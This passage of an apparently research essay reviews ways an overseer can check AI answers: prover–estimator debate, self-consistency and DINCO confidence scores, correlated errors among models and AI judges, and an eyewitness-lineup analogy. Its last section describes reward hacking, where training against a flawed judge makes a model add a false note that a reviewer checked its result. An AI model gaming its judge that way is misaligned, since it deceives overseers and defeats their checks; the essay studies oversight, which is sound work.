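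The results also depend heavily on other assumptions. The question must break down, level by level, into pieces that people judge correctly, and the main results cover questions where both a "yes" and a "no" would have a checkable proof. The guarantee for the estimator also assumes that the prover's strategy stays fixed while the estimator responds to it, and it applies to the end point of training, which real training may not reach. Stability is hard enough to define that an early version of the paper defined it wrongly and had an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits the effect of changes in each claim's overall probability, whereas the early version used probabilities conditional on other claims.

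Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when their claims rest on imprecise human judgement. But only unstable arguments support some correct answers, and the protocol rejects these answers along with the false ones because it has no way to distinguish them.

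## Why other answers may serve best as a consistency check

In prover–estimator debate, Bob can defeat an argument by adding up small doubts about its steps, without offering another answer. An overseer can also find reasons for doubt in the model's other answers. If a model answers 128 to the letters problem but was almost as likely to answer 256 or 704, the overseer has a reason to distrust 128 before reading any of the solutions. On this view, other answers are useful because they show how consistently the model gives the first one, and the overseer doesn't have to rank them. That should also keep tone and length from affecting the verdict, since the overseer can count conflicting answers without judging how they are written.

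### Showing a model its own samples

An early version of the idea comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then asked each model whether its own answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true".

In a second version, the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the model, under the words "Here are some brainstormed ideas". For the question of who was the third president of the United States, the list was James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The list was followed by a possible answer, James Monroe, and the question of whether it was (A) true or (B) false.

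The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, school mathematics problems and short Python programs. Kadavath and colleagues measured the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't). A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Listing the samples clearly improved self-evaluation on the three tasks with short answers, but helped less with programs and mathematics problems. Combining the samples with twenty worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

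The experiment doesn't show why the samples helped. The model may have recognised Jefferson as the right answer once it saw the name, which would be a benefit of comparison. Or it may have lowered its confidence in Monroe because its own answers varied so much, which would be a consistency check.

Later models are worse at this kind of self-evaluation. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six recent open-weight models before and after that training. They asked for P(True) on each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, so always answering 25 per cent would have given a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.099 before the training to 0.183 after it, in the usual chat format.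 Gemma 3 27B's rose from 0.180 to 0.317, far worse than the constant guess. On average, P(True) was also 16 percentage points higher when the same answer was presented as the model's own rather than the user's.

Listing other answers may no longer correct this overconfidence. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 48 per cent of factual questions that had a single correct answer. Its average P(True) was 79 per cent when it saw only its own answer and 88 per cent when it also saw other candidates. Its average confidence therefore moved further from its accuracy, though it might still have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

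### Counting how often the answers agree

In a simpler check, the overseer puts the same question to the model several times and counts how many answers match the one under review, without asking the model to evaluate anything. This is sampling agreement, which many papers call self-consistency. For the same Llama model on the same questions, agreement averaged 51 per cent, close to the model's accuracy of 48 per cent.

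Agreement is misleading when a question has more than one correct answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues use the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Out of 20 answers, 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so 18 are correct, but only 30 per cent agree with acetaminophen. On questions with six correct answers, Llama's accuracy rose to 62 per cent while its average agreement fell to 36 per cent. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar with programs, where larger models often wrote several different correct solutions. Much of the open-ended work that needs oversight also has more than one correct answer, so a useful check has to count only the answers that contradict each other.

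Agreement can also overstate how reliable an answer is, because a model may repeat the same mistake in every sample. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, try to make the model vary such answers by putting an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace follows the remark that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They measure how little the spread of answers changes when they add such sentences.

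Wu and colleagues measure how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, using the area under the curve (AUC), where chance is 0.50. Averaged over 16 models, changing the context gave an AUC of 0.92 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.86 for sampling agreement. On school statistics questions the figures were 0.60 and 0.58, so on some subjects neither check helps an overseer much.

### Scoring each rival separately

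Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, combine sampling agreement with a different use of the model's other answers. They argue that a model may accept almost any claim about a subject on which it has little information, a weakness they call suggestibility. Such a model might report 60 per cent confidence that a person named Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and 60 per cent again when asked separately about 1990.

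*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern. When models answered a question incorrectly, their confidence in that answer and in the correct one differed by less than one percentage point on average.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO, has the model produce rival answers and then asks for its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. It divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, including the original. If the model gives 60 per cent to both its original answer, 1980, and a rival, 1990, the confidence in 1980 becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or 50 per cent. If it also gives 60 per cent to 1985, the confidence in 1980 becomes 0.6 / 1.8, or 33 per cent. DINCO never divides by less than 1, so rivals can lower confidence in an answer but can't raise it. If the model gives only 10 per cent to 1990 and 5 per cent to 1985, the total is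 75 per cent and the confidence in 1980 stays at 60 per cent.

The rivals may overlap, so the full formula gives each one two weights. If f(c) is the model's stated confidence in a claim c, and c₀ is the claim under review, the adjusted confidence is

f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · k(c)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. A small language model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another supplies both weights.

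The first weight, u, keeps duplicates from being counted twice. Suppose the rivals are "born in 1990" and "his birth year is 1990", each at 60 per cent. Counting both in full would cut the confidence in 1980 to 33 per cent, though the model has offered only one real alternative. Because each sentence implies the other, each gets a weight of one half, and the confidence in 1980 is 50 per cent.

The second weight, k, is the estimated probability that the rival contradicts the original claim. "Born in the 1980s" is compatible with "born in 1980", so k should be close to 0 and the result should stay the same. The headache answer should also be unaffected, since recommending ibuprofen doesn't contradict recommending acetaminophen.

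These weights make a large difference. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measure calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, with larger groups counting for more. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the divided confidence had an error of 0.171 with the weights and 0.358 without them. The error for the undivided P(True) was 0.240, so dividing without the weights was worse than not dividing at all.

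DINCO's final score is the average of this adjusted confidence and sampling agreement. If the adjusted confidence in 1980 is 33 per cent and two of five fresh samples also give 1980, the score is about 37 per cent. DINCO includes both because the answer a model is most likely to write often isn't the one it rates most highly. For Qwen3-8B, the two answers matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

### How much DINCO improves calibration

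Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on trivia, on harder factual questions written to challenge leading models, and on individual claims in model-written biographies. The table gives the calibration error (lower is better) of DINCO and its two strongest competitors, sampling agreement and the probability the model assigned to its answer when writing it. They used this probability only for short answers.

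| Model and task | Sampling agreement | Probability of the answer | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.233 | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.065 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.303 | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1, harder questions | 0.220 | 0.263 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder questions | 0.170 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.162 | – | 0.076 |
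| Gemma 3 4B, biographies | 0.197 | – | 0.172 |

DINCO's average improvement over the best competing method was 0.077 on trivia, 0.092 on the harder questions and 0.055 on biographies. The first two figures compare DINCO with the answer's own probability for every model, even where sampling agreement did better. Against the better competitor for each model, the average gains are about 0.03 and 0.07. GPT-4.1 accounts for nearly all of the gain on the harder questions, and DINCO did worse than the answer's own probability for the smallest Qwen model.

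For flaw detection, ranking matters more than calibration, because an overseer can move the threshold if all the scores are too high. On trivia, DINCO's AUC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the best competitor's for each model. On the harder questions, DINCO's AUC was slightly lower than the AUC of the answer's own probability (0.79 against 0.80 for GPT-4.1, and 0.76 against 0.77 for Gemini).

More sampling doesn't produce the same benefit. DINCO needs about ten calls to the model, five for samples and five for rival answers. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, it beat agreement across 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation and was hardly better than agreement across 10. Repeated sampling gives a more precise estimate of how often the model says 1980, but it can't show that the model would also have accepted 1990.

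DINCO is less useful to an overseer who can't see the model's internal probabilities. In a version that used only the text of GPT-4.1's responses, the AUC fell to 0.61, well below the 0.75 from plain sampling agreement.

The method works only if the model scores each answer without seeing the others, whereas people who favour comparison want the overseer to see both answers at once. When a model lists several answers with a confidence for each, it can simply make the numbers add up to 100 per cent, which hides that it would have accepted any of them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested this kind of listing, and the calibration error was 0.34 for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1.

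### Choosing a winner by tournament

Tournaments also use a model's other answers, but in the opposite way. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), a model writes eight solutions to a problem, which then compete in a knockout tournament. Five AI judges decide each match, each considering one aspect, such as logical soundness. Every judge compares the two solutions in both orders, and its preference counts only if it stays the same. Otherwise, its vote goes to one of the two at random.

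The judges can also answer "no preference", because both solutions may be right or both wrong, and a forced choice would add noise. One match compared two solutions to a problem about arranging the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle. Both included the same restrictions on which numbers could be neighbours, but one wrongly counted rotations as the same arrangement and gave 8 instead of 56. Four judges preferred the correct solution, and the fifth, which was checking units, had no preference.

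Each method chose one of eight answers from GPT-5.2, and the table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct. The judges were copies of a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

| How the answer was chosen | AIME | Harvard–MIT tournament | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| Most approvals from five judges who see one solution at a time | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
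| Knockout, one general judgement per match | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 |
| Knockout, five general judgements per match | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| Knockout, five judges with different aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

With the same five aspects, comparing solutions was 2 to 5 points better than approving them separately. Some of that gain may come from the separate judges being able to answer only "yes" or "no", as with the code rubric earlier. General comparisons did worse than separate approvals even with five judgements per match, so showing a judge two solutions was not enough by itself. The knockout also gives judges up to about four times as much text to read.

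The judges were good at comparing solutions, preferring the correct one in 78 to 92 per cent of matches between a correct and an incorrect solution, depending on the subject and the models. But a knockout tournament always produces a winner, even when all eight solutions are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems, 85 per cent of the winners were wrong. If every judge returns "no preference", the tournament picks a solution at random, and an overseer deciding whether to rely on the answer would want to know that this had happened. An overseer could use the tournament to choose an answer and the disagreement among the eight solutions to decide how far to trust it.

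### Checks that need no correct answer

Consistency checks are most attractive when nobody can grade the answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used chess as a test case in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), because engines play far better than any person who might check their judgements. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

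In a test of 200,000 positions, the chess engine Leela gave equivalent boards ratings that differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of cases, or about 180 positions. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0. A beginner can see that these estimates conflict without knowing the correct one. Such failures are rare in strong engines, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random testing.

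Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts, whose correct answers are not yet known. For 11 per cent of questions, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent. They then told the model to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. This cut the share to 3 per cent, but the share of questions where rewording changed the forecast by more than 20 points rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. The instruction improved the model's results on the check it described, but apparently did not make its forecasts more coherent in general.

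*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how badly a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either party that pays $1 if that party wins. A trader can sell it one ticket for each party, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The paper's measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets, so the profits are smaller, but the principle is the same.

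Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions. The correlations varied a lot with the type of check. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for a check that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. They were 0.60 and −0.36 for a check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Part of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

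Current models still contradict themselves when they forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models did very well on simple checks of this kind, but those checks covered the possible outcomes of a single event, and a model that considers the outcomes together can easily make their probabilities add up. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 related questions separately, with web search. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100 per cent by about 22 points.

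### What an inconsistency leaves open

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says that a candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. This is impossible, since anyone who wins by 5 per cent has also won by 1 per cent. Setting both forecasts to 45 per cent removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it wrong. DINCO has the same problem when it turns 60 and 60 into 50 and 50, because the total doesn't show whether 1980 or 1990 is the better answer.

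An overseer has to look at the reasons for each forecast to find out which one to change. Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions. A language model that had not been trained for the task removed every contradiction when asked to make the forecasts consistent, but it made the Brier score 4 per cent worse. A small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts improved the score by 9.3 per cent and removed most of the contradictions. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 per cent. The contradictions were a good reason to examine the forecasts more closely, but most of the gain in accuracy came from comparing the arguments, which the overseer would avoid doing under the fourth view.

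Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of their checks, including the one on opposites. Fluri and colleagues note more generally that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no errors.

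## Can a comparison reveal a flaw that both answers share

Two answers that make the same mistake pass a consistency check, and an overseer who compares them sees no difference at the point where they go wrong. For example, the 128 and 256 solutions to the letters problem both leave out letter 9's late arrival. Comparing them might still help indirectly, because they differ over whether letter 9 can be finished before lunch, and an overseer who thinks about that may then ask when else it could arrive. But the verdict "256 is better" would not include that insight.

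### What a preference leaves out

The constant that drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula can even be different for each question. Let c(x) be any amount that depends on the question x but not on the answer. Adding it to both rewards gives

σ([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

The c(x) terms cancel, so the preference labels fit equally well whatever c(x) is. However many of these labels a developer collects, they can't tell from them whether either answer to a question was acceptable. A trained reward model gives each question an overall reward level, but the labels don't determine it.

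This may not matter for training. The usual RLHF objective rewards high scores and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that changing every answer's score by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which model does best on that objective. It matters much more to an overseer deciding whether to rely on an answer.

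Suppose two answers to one prompt receive scores of 6 and 5, and two answers to another prompt receive 3 and 2. The Bradley–Terry prediction is the same for both pairs because it depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 1 each time. The second pair may have scored lower because its grader was harsh or because both answers contain the same serious error. Subtracting the scores removes the effect of a harsh grader, which is useful, but it also removes any sign of a shared error, which would be the most important fact about the pair.

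### Learning from scores or from differences

Lee and colleagues work out when subtraction helps a reward model learn. In their setting, a developer has N_x prompts with several scored answers to each, N answers in all. The true reward is

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x),

where f is the part the model can learn and b is an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt. One method fits the scores themselves. The other fits the differences between scores for the same prompt, from which b(x) drops out.

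When the model chooses f from a finite set of candidate functions, the error in its estimates of how answers to the same prompt differ is at most, leaving out constant factors,

- 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N] · log(K/δ) for scores, and
- [F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(K/δ) for differences.

K is the number of candidates, F the largest value any of them takes, R the largest reward and σ² the noise in the scores. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The important term is ε, the best candidate's average squared error, which can come entirely from b(x). More data shrinks every term in the first bound except 2ε, and the second bound has no such term.

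A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method is better, but Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which, with enough prompts, learning from differences almost certainly finds the best answers and learning from scores does not.

When f is a weighted sum of known features, neither raw scores nor differences are always the better guide. Raw scores are better if answers to the same prompt seldom differ in the way that matters, because most differences then carry little information. In a simulation, raw scores did better when b(x) was zero, but differences overtook them as b(x) grew.

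Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on 1,000 real prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, learning from differences did significantly better for all three. With 512, it reduced regret, the shortfall between the chosen answer and the best one available, by 10 to 24 per cent. With fewer than 64, it had no such consistent advantage, and an overseer shown a single contrast answer has only two answers to compare.

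Regret also misses shared flaws. It compares the chosen answer with the best available answer to the same prompt, so b(x) cancels too. If all 512 answers to a prompt contained the same error, neither method would penalize it. Lee and colleagues call b(x) a nuisance, which is reasonable for choosing among answers, but b(x) may be what the overseer most needs to know when approving or rejecting a single answer. That would help explain why the Qwen3-8B judge trained only on pairs barely improved at deciding whether a single answer met a criterion.

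### How often the contrast is sound

A contrast answer can expose a flaw only if it doesn't have the same flaw. Suppose each answer is flawed 30 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, exactly one of the two is flawed in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of pairs. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, that share falls to

2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ),

where μ is the chance that an answer is sound. The formula follows from the analysis of repeated calls to one model by Yi Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*.

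| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers sound | 49% | 59.5% |
| Exactly one flawed | 42% | 21% |
| Both flawed | 9% | 19.5% |
| Chance that a flawed answer meets a sound contrast | 70% | 35% |

A correlation of 0.5 would arise, for example, if the model had a 70 per cent chance of success on half the questions and was certain to succeed or certain to fail on each of the others. It would then always fail on 15 per cent of all questions, and these would account for half of its flawed answers. Extra samples don't help on those questions. If the samples were independent, there would be a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one of five contrast answers shown with a flawed answer was sound. In this example the chance is 49.9 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent, however many contrast answers are added.

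### How far models' errors coincide

Repeated calls to one model may be more correlated than this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated accept-or-reject ratings of the same items, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If answers repeated their errors as reliably as those ratings did, exactly one of two answers would be flawed in 3 to 21 per cent of pairs.

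Different models also tend to make mistakes on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs with known labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

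Those studies measured errors in judging, but models that answer questions show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 and 13 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a rate of 87 per cent on questions about Colombian law.

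This matters because an overseer can see that something is wrong when two flawed answers disagree, whereas two that match look like confirmation. With the same 30 per cent error rate, consider questions that have one right answer. If errors are independent and two wrong answers match a third of the time, the answers agree in 52 per cent of pairs, and 6 per cent of those agreements are wrong. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 and two wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of agreements are wrong. Agreement is still reassuring, since the starting risk was 30 per cent, but much less so than if the errors were independent.

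Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for their developer and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each option.

Part of the trend could come from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. These cases make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors because it makes fewer real ones. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the labels hardly changed the correlation among their weaker judges, which was about 0.21. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence about judges that are wrong on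 8 per cent of pairs.

An AI judge may share the flaw too. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key, and the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51 per cent. When a judge and both answers come from similar models, the same fact could be missing from both answers and from the judge's knowledge.

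### Witnesses at a police lineup

Psychologists have studied a human version of this problem for decades. A typical police lineup has one suspect and five fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, nobody in the lineup is the culprit, and the witness should choose nobody. In laboratory studies, participants watch a staged crime, so researchers know whether the culprit is in the lineup.

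In 1985 Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells compared simultaneous lineups, where witnesses see all the faces together, with sequential ones, where they say yes or no to each face in turn and only the first yes counts. Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, give the results:

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who identified the culprit | 58% | 50% |
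| Witnesses who identified the innocent suspect when the culprit was absent | 43% | 17% |

Lindsay and Wells argued that seeing all the faces in a lineup together leads witnesses to pick whoever looks most like their memory of the culprit. That works when the culprit is present, but otherwise the closest match is an innocent person. An overseer who prefers 256 to 128 and then relies on 256 makes the same mistake if both answers are wrong.

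Wixted and Mickes replied that the sequential format may only make witnesses more reluctant to choose. Supporters of sequential lineups often cited their higher ratio of correct to false identifications. But that ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at recognising the culprit. In one of Wixted and Mickes' examples, a lenient witness identifies a guilty suspect 66 per cent of the time and an innocent one 34 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.9. For a much stricter witness with the same memory, the figures are 25 and 2 per cent, a ratio of 12.5.

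Researchers separate ability from caution by plotting correct against false identifications at every level of confidence. Simultaneous lineups did better in all of the first three studies to do this. Wixted and Mickes suggested that seeing the faces together shows a witness which features are useless. If the witness remembers a young white man with an oval face and small eyes, and the police have filled the lineup with young white men, only face shape and eye size can identify the culprit.

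The worked example counts four features: age, race, face shape and eye size. A feature that matches the witness's memory adds an average of 1 to a face's familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.25. One that doesn't match adds an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When the witness counts all four features, an innocent suspect who matches only on age and race averages 2, and a guilty suspect who matches on all four averages 4. Dividing the gap of 2 by the typical spread gives a discriminability of 0.84, on a scale much like d′. If the witness ignores age and race, the gap stays the same but there is less noise, so discriminability rises to 1.25.

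Some evidence supports this account. In a 2012 experiment by Scott Gronlund and colleagues, witnesses did about as well with a sequential lineup as with a simultaneous one when the suspect was fifth in the sequence, because by then they had seen enough faces to notice what all of them shared. This was not the case when the suspect was second.

*Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* points out that the two theories make opposite predictions about which format is better. The dispute has moved in favour of Wixted and Mickes but is not quite settled. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* reports that some laboratory studies find no difference, but that every significant difference in discriminability has favoured simultaneous lineups. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports that studies using these curves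 find simultaneous lineups better or equal.

The main objection is that the curves may not measure memory alone. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* simulated both formats with identical memories and still got different curves. In a sequential lineup, a lenient witness often picks a filler, which ends the procedure before the witness reaches the culprit.

Even if Wixted and Mickes are right about lineups, their explanation suggests that comparing two answers won't reveal a flaw they share. Ignoring age and race helps a witness because everyone in the lineup is chosen to match on them. An overseer who ignores whatever two answers have in common will likewise get better at ranking them, as a reward model can when b(x) drops out, but will also ignore any error they share. Pairs of answers also lack a protection that lineups have, which is that the police already know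 the fillers are innocent and can tell when a witness has wrongly picked one.

### Letting the overseer reject both answers

The simplest remedy is to let the overseer answer "both bad". This has to be a separate option from "no preference", which in the tournaments described earlier could mean either that both solutions were right or that both were wrong.

With that option, a reward model can learn how good each answer is, as well as how much better one is than the other. Suppose the bar for an acceptable answer is 4, and an overseer accepts an answer scoring r with probability σ(r − 4). The overseer would accept answers scoring 6 and 5 with probabilities of 88 and 73 per cent, and answers scoring 3 and 2 with probabilities of 27 and 12 per cent. Adding c(x) to the scores now changes the model's predictions, so it can learn from the labels that the second pair is worse.

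But overseers can only use the option to report a flaw they notice. Witnesses at a lineup can already say that the culprit isn't there, and 43 per cent of those in the simultaneous condition still identified the innocent suspect.

An overseer could also combine the comparison with an absolute threshold. Wixted and Mickes describe a strategy called "best above criterion", in which the witness finds the closest match in a lineup and identifies that person only if the match is good enough. They argue that police who want fewer false identifications should keep simultaneous lineups and set a stricter threshold.

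The threshold for accepting an answer has to be stricter after a comparison, because the overseer tends to pick the answer whose quality they have overestimated. In the noise model with d′ = 1 and the threshold halfway between sound and flawed answers, a single flawed answer passes 31 per cent of the time. If both answers are flawed and the overseer's errors in judging them are independent, the better-looking one passes 1 − 0.69² = 52 per cent of the time. To bring that back to 31 per cent, the threshold would have to rise almost to the level of the average sound answer, and nearly half of sound answers judged alone would then fail.

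The overseer could also grade the first answer before seeing the second, so that a worse second answer can't make the first look acceptable. Asking for the errors in each answer as well as a preference should help, since translators marked shared errors more consistently when they marked translations side by side.

### Where the contrast comes from

None of these remedies makes a shared flaw easier to see, because that requires a contrast answer without the flaw. At least in mathematics, a different model is more likely to supply one than another sample from the same model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems, and its most common answer was right 36.7 per cent of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four different models, each of which attempted the problem once, was right 56.7 per cent of the time. That equals the highest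 score that any method of choosing among the single model's 12 solutions could have reached.

The advantage was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, at 2.6 points, which could be chance. The whole panel never gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but it did so on 3 per cent of the science questions and 14 per cent of a broad set of ten-option questions. Using different models therefore protects better against calculation errors than against misconceptions that they all learned.

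A second model from another company won't necessarily make different errors. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies as within Google's Gemini family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar two models' texts were by how well a compression program could use one to shorten the other. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, after correcting for chance). How much the models' answers differed in meaning was almost unrelated to correlated failure. The link with text similarity is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that making two models write differently would make their errors differ.

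A weaker model can also provide variety. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and smaller open-weight judges. Suppose a frontier model is wrong 8 per cent of the time and a smaller one 34 per cent, roughly the rates in their test. When the frontier model is wrong, the smaller one is right about 55 per cent of the time. A second frontier model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, is right about 40 per cent of the time. But when the first frontier model is right, the smaller model contradicts it 33 per cent of the time, and the second frontier model only 4 per cent. The smaller model therefore catches more errors but raises many more false alarms, which the overseer has to be able to dismiss.

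Comparing answers from more models doesn't remove the need to recognise which answer is correct. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, so there was nearly always a correct answer to compare with the others. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Using a trusted reference answer for comparison avoids the problem of shared flaws, but an overseer who had one for every question would hardly need the comparison. A small set of questions with trusted answers is more realistic, and the developer can use it to choose a source of contrasting answers. For each question, the developer collects one answer from the model under review and one from each possible source, then counts how often each source's answer is sound when the model's is flawed. The result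 holds only for similar questions, and a misconception shared by whoever wrote the trusted answers would still go unnoticed.

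## Does the benefit survive training against the judge

The reward models and judges in the last section assessed fixed answers. In training, the judge's verdicts change the model's answers, so the judge may soon be reading answers unlike any its developers tested it on. A contrast answer that helps a judge on a fixed test set could then stop helping, or start to do harm.

### Why a good test score is not enough

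Suppose one answer in a thousand ends with a note that an independent reviewer has checked the result, and the judge gives these answers a reward of 1 and all others 0.7. Even if every answer with the note is wrong, this weakness lowers the judge's accuracy on a test set by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so its developers are unlikely to notice.

At the optimum of the usual RLHF objective, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

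π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, r(y) is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from that model. If β = 0.1, the extra 0.3 of reward makes the note e³, or about 20, times more common relative to other answers, and its share rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. If β = 0.03, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 96 per cent of answers carry the note. The judge is no worse than before, but it now reads almost nothing except answers it can't assess.

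An experiment by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, shows that a checker's test score can be a poor predictor of the result of training with it. They trained a small model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, and used several checkers to compare its answers with the known ones. The checkers' test was a set of hard cases on which a rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. A small AI checker agreed with human labels on 83 per cent of these cases and a much larger one on 95 per cent. The program agreed on only 6 per cent, a misleadingly low figure because of how the cases were selected. Training with the larger AI checker raised the model's average benchmark score from 13.3 to 31.8, and training with the program raised it to 16.3, but training with the small AI checker lowered it to 9.5. A developer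 using this test to choose between the program and the small checker would have favoured the small checker, even though training with it made the model worse.

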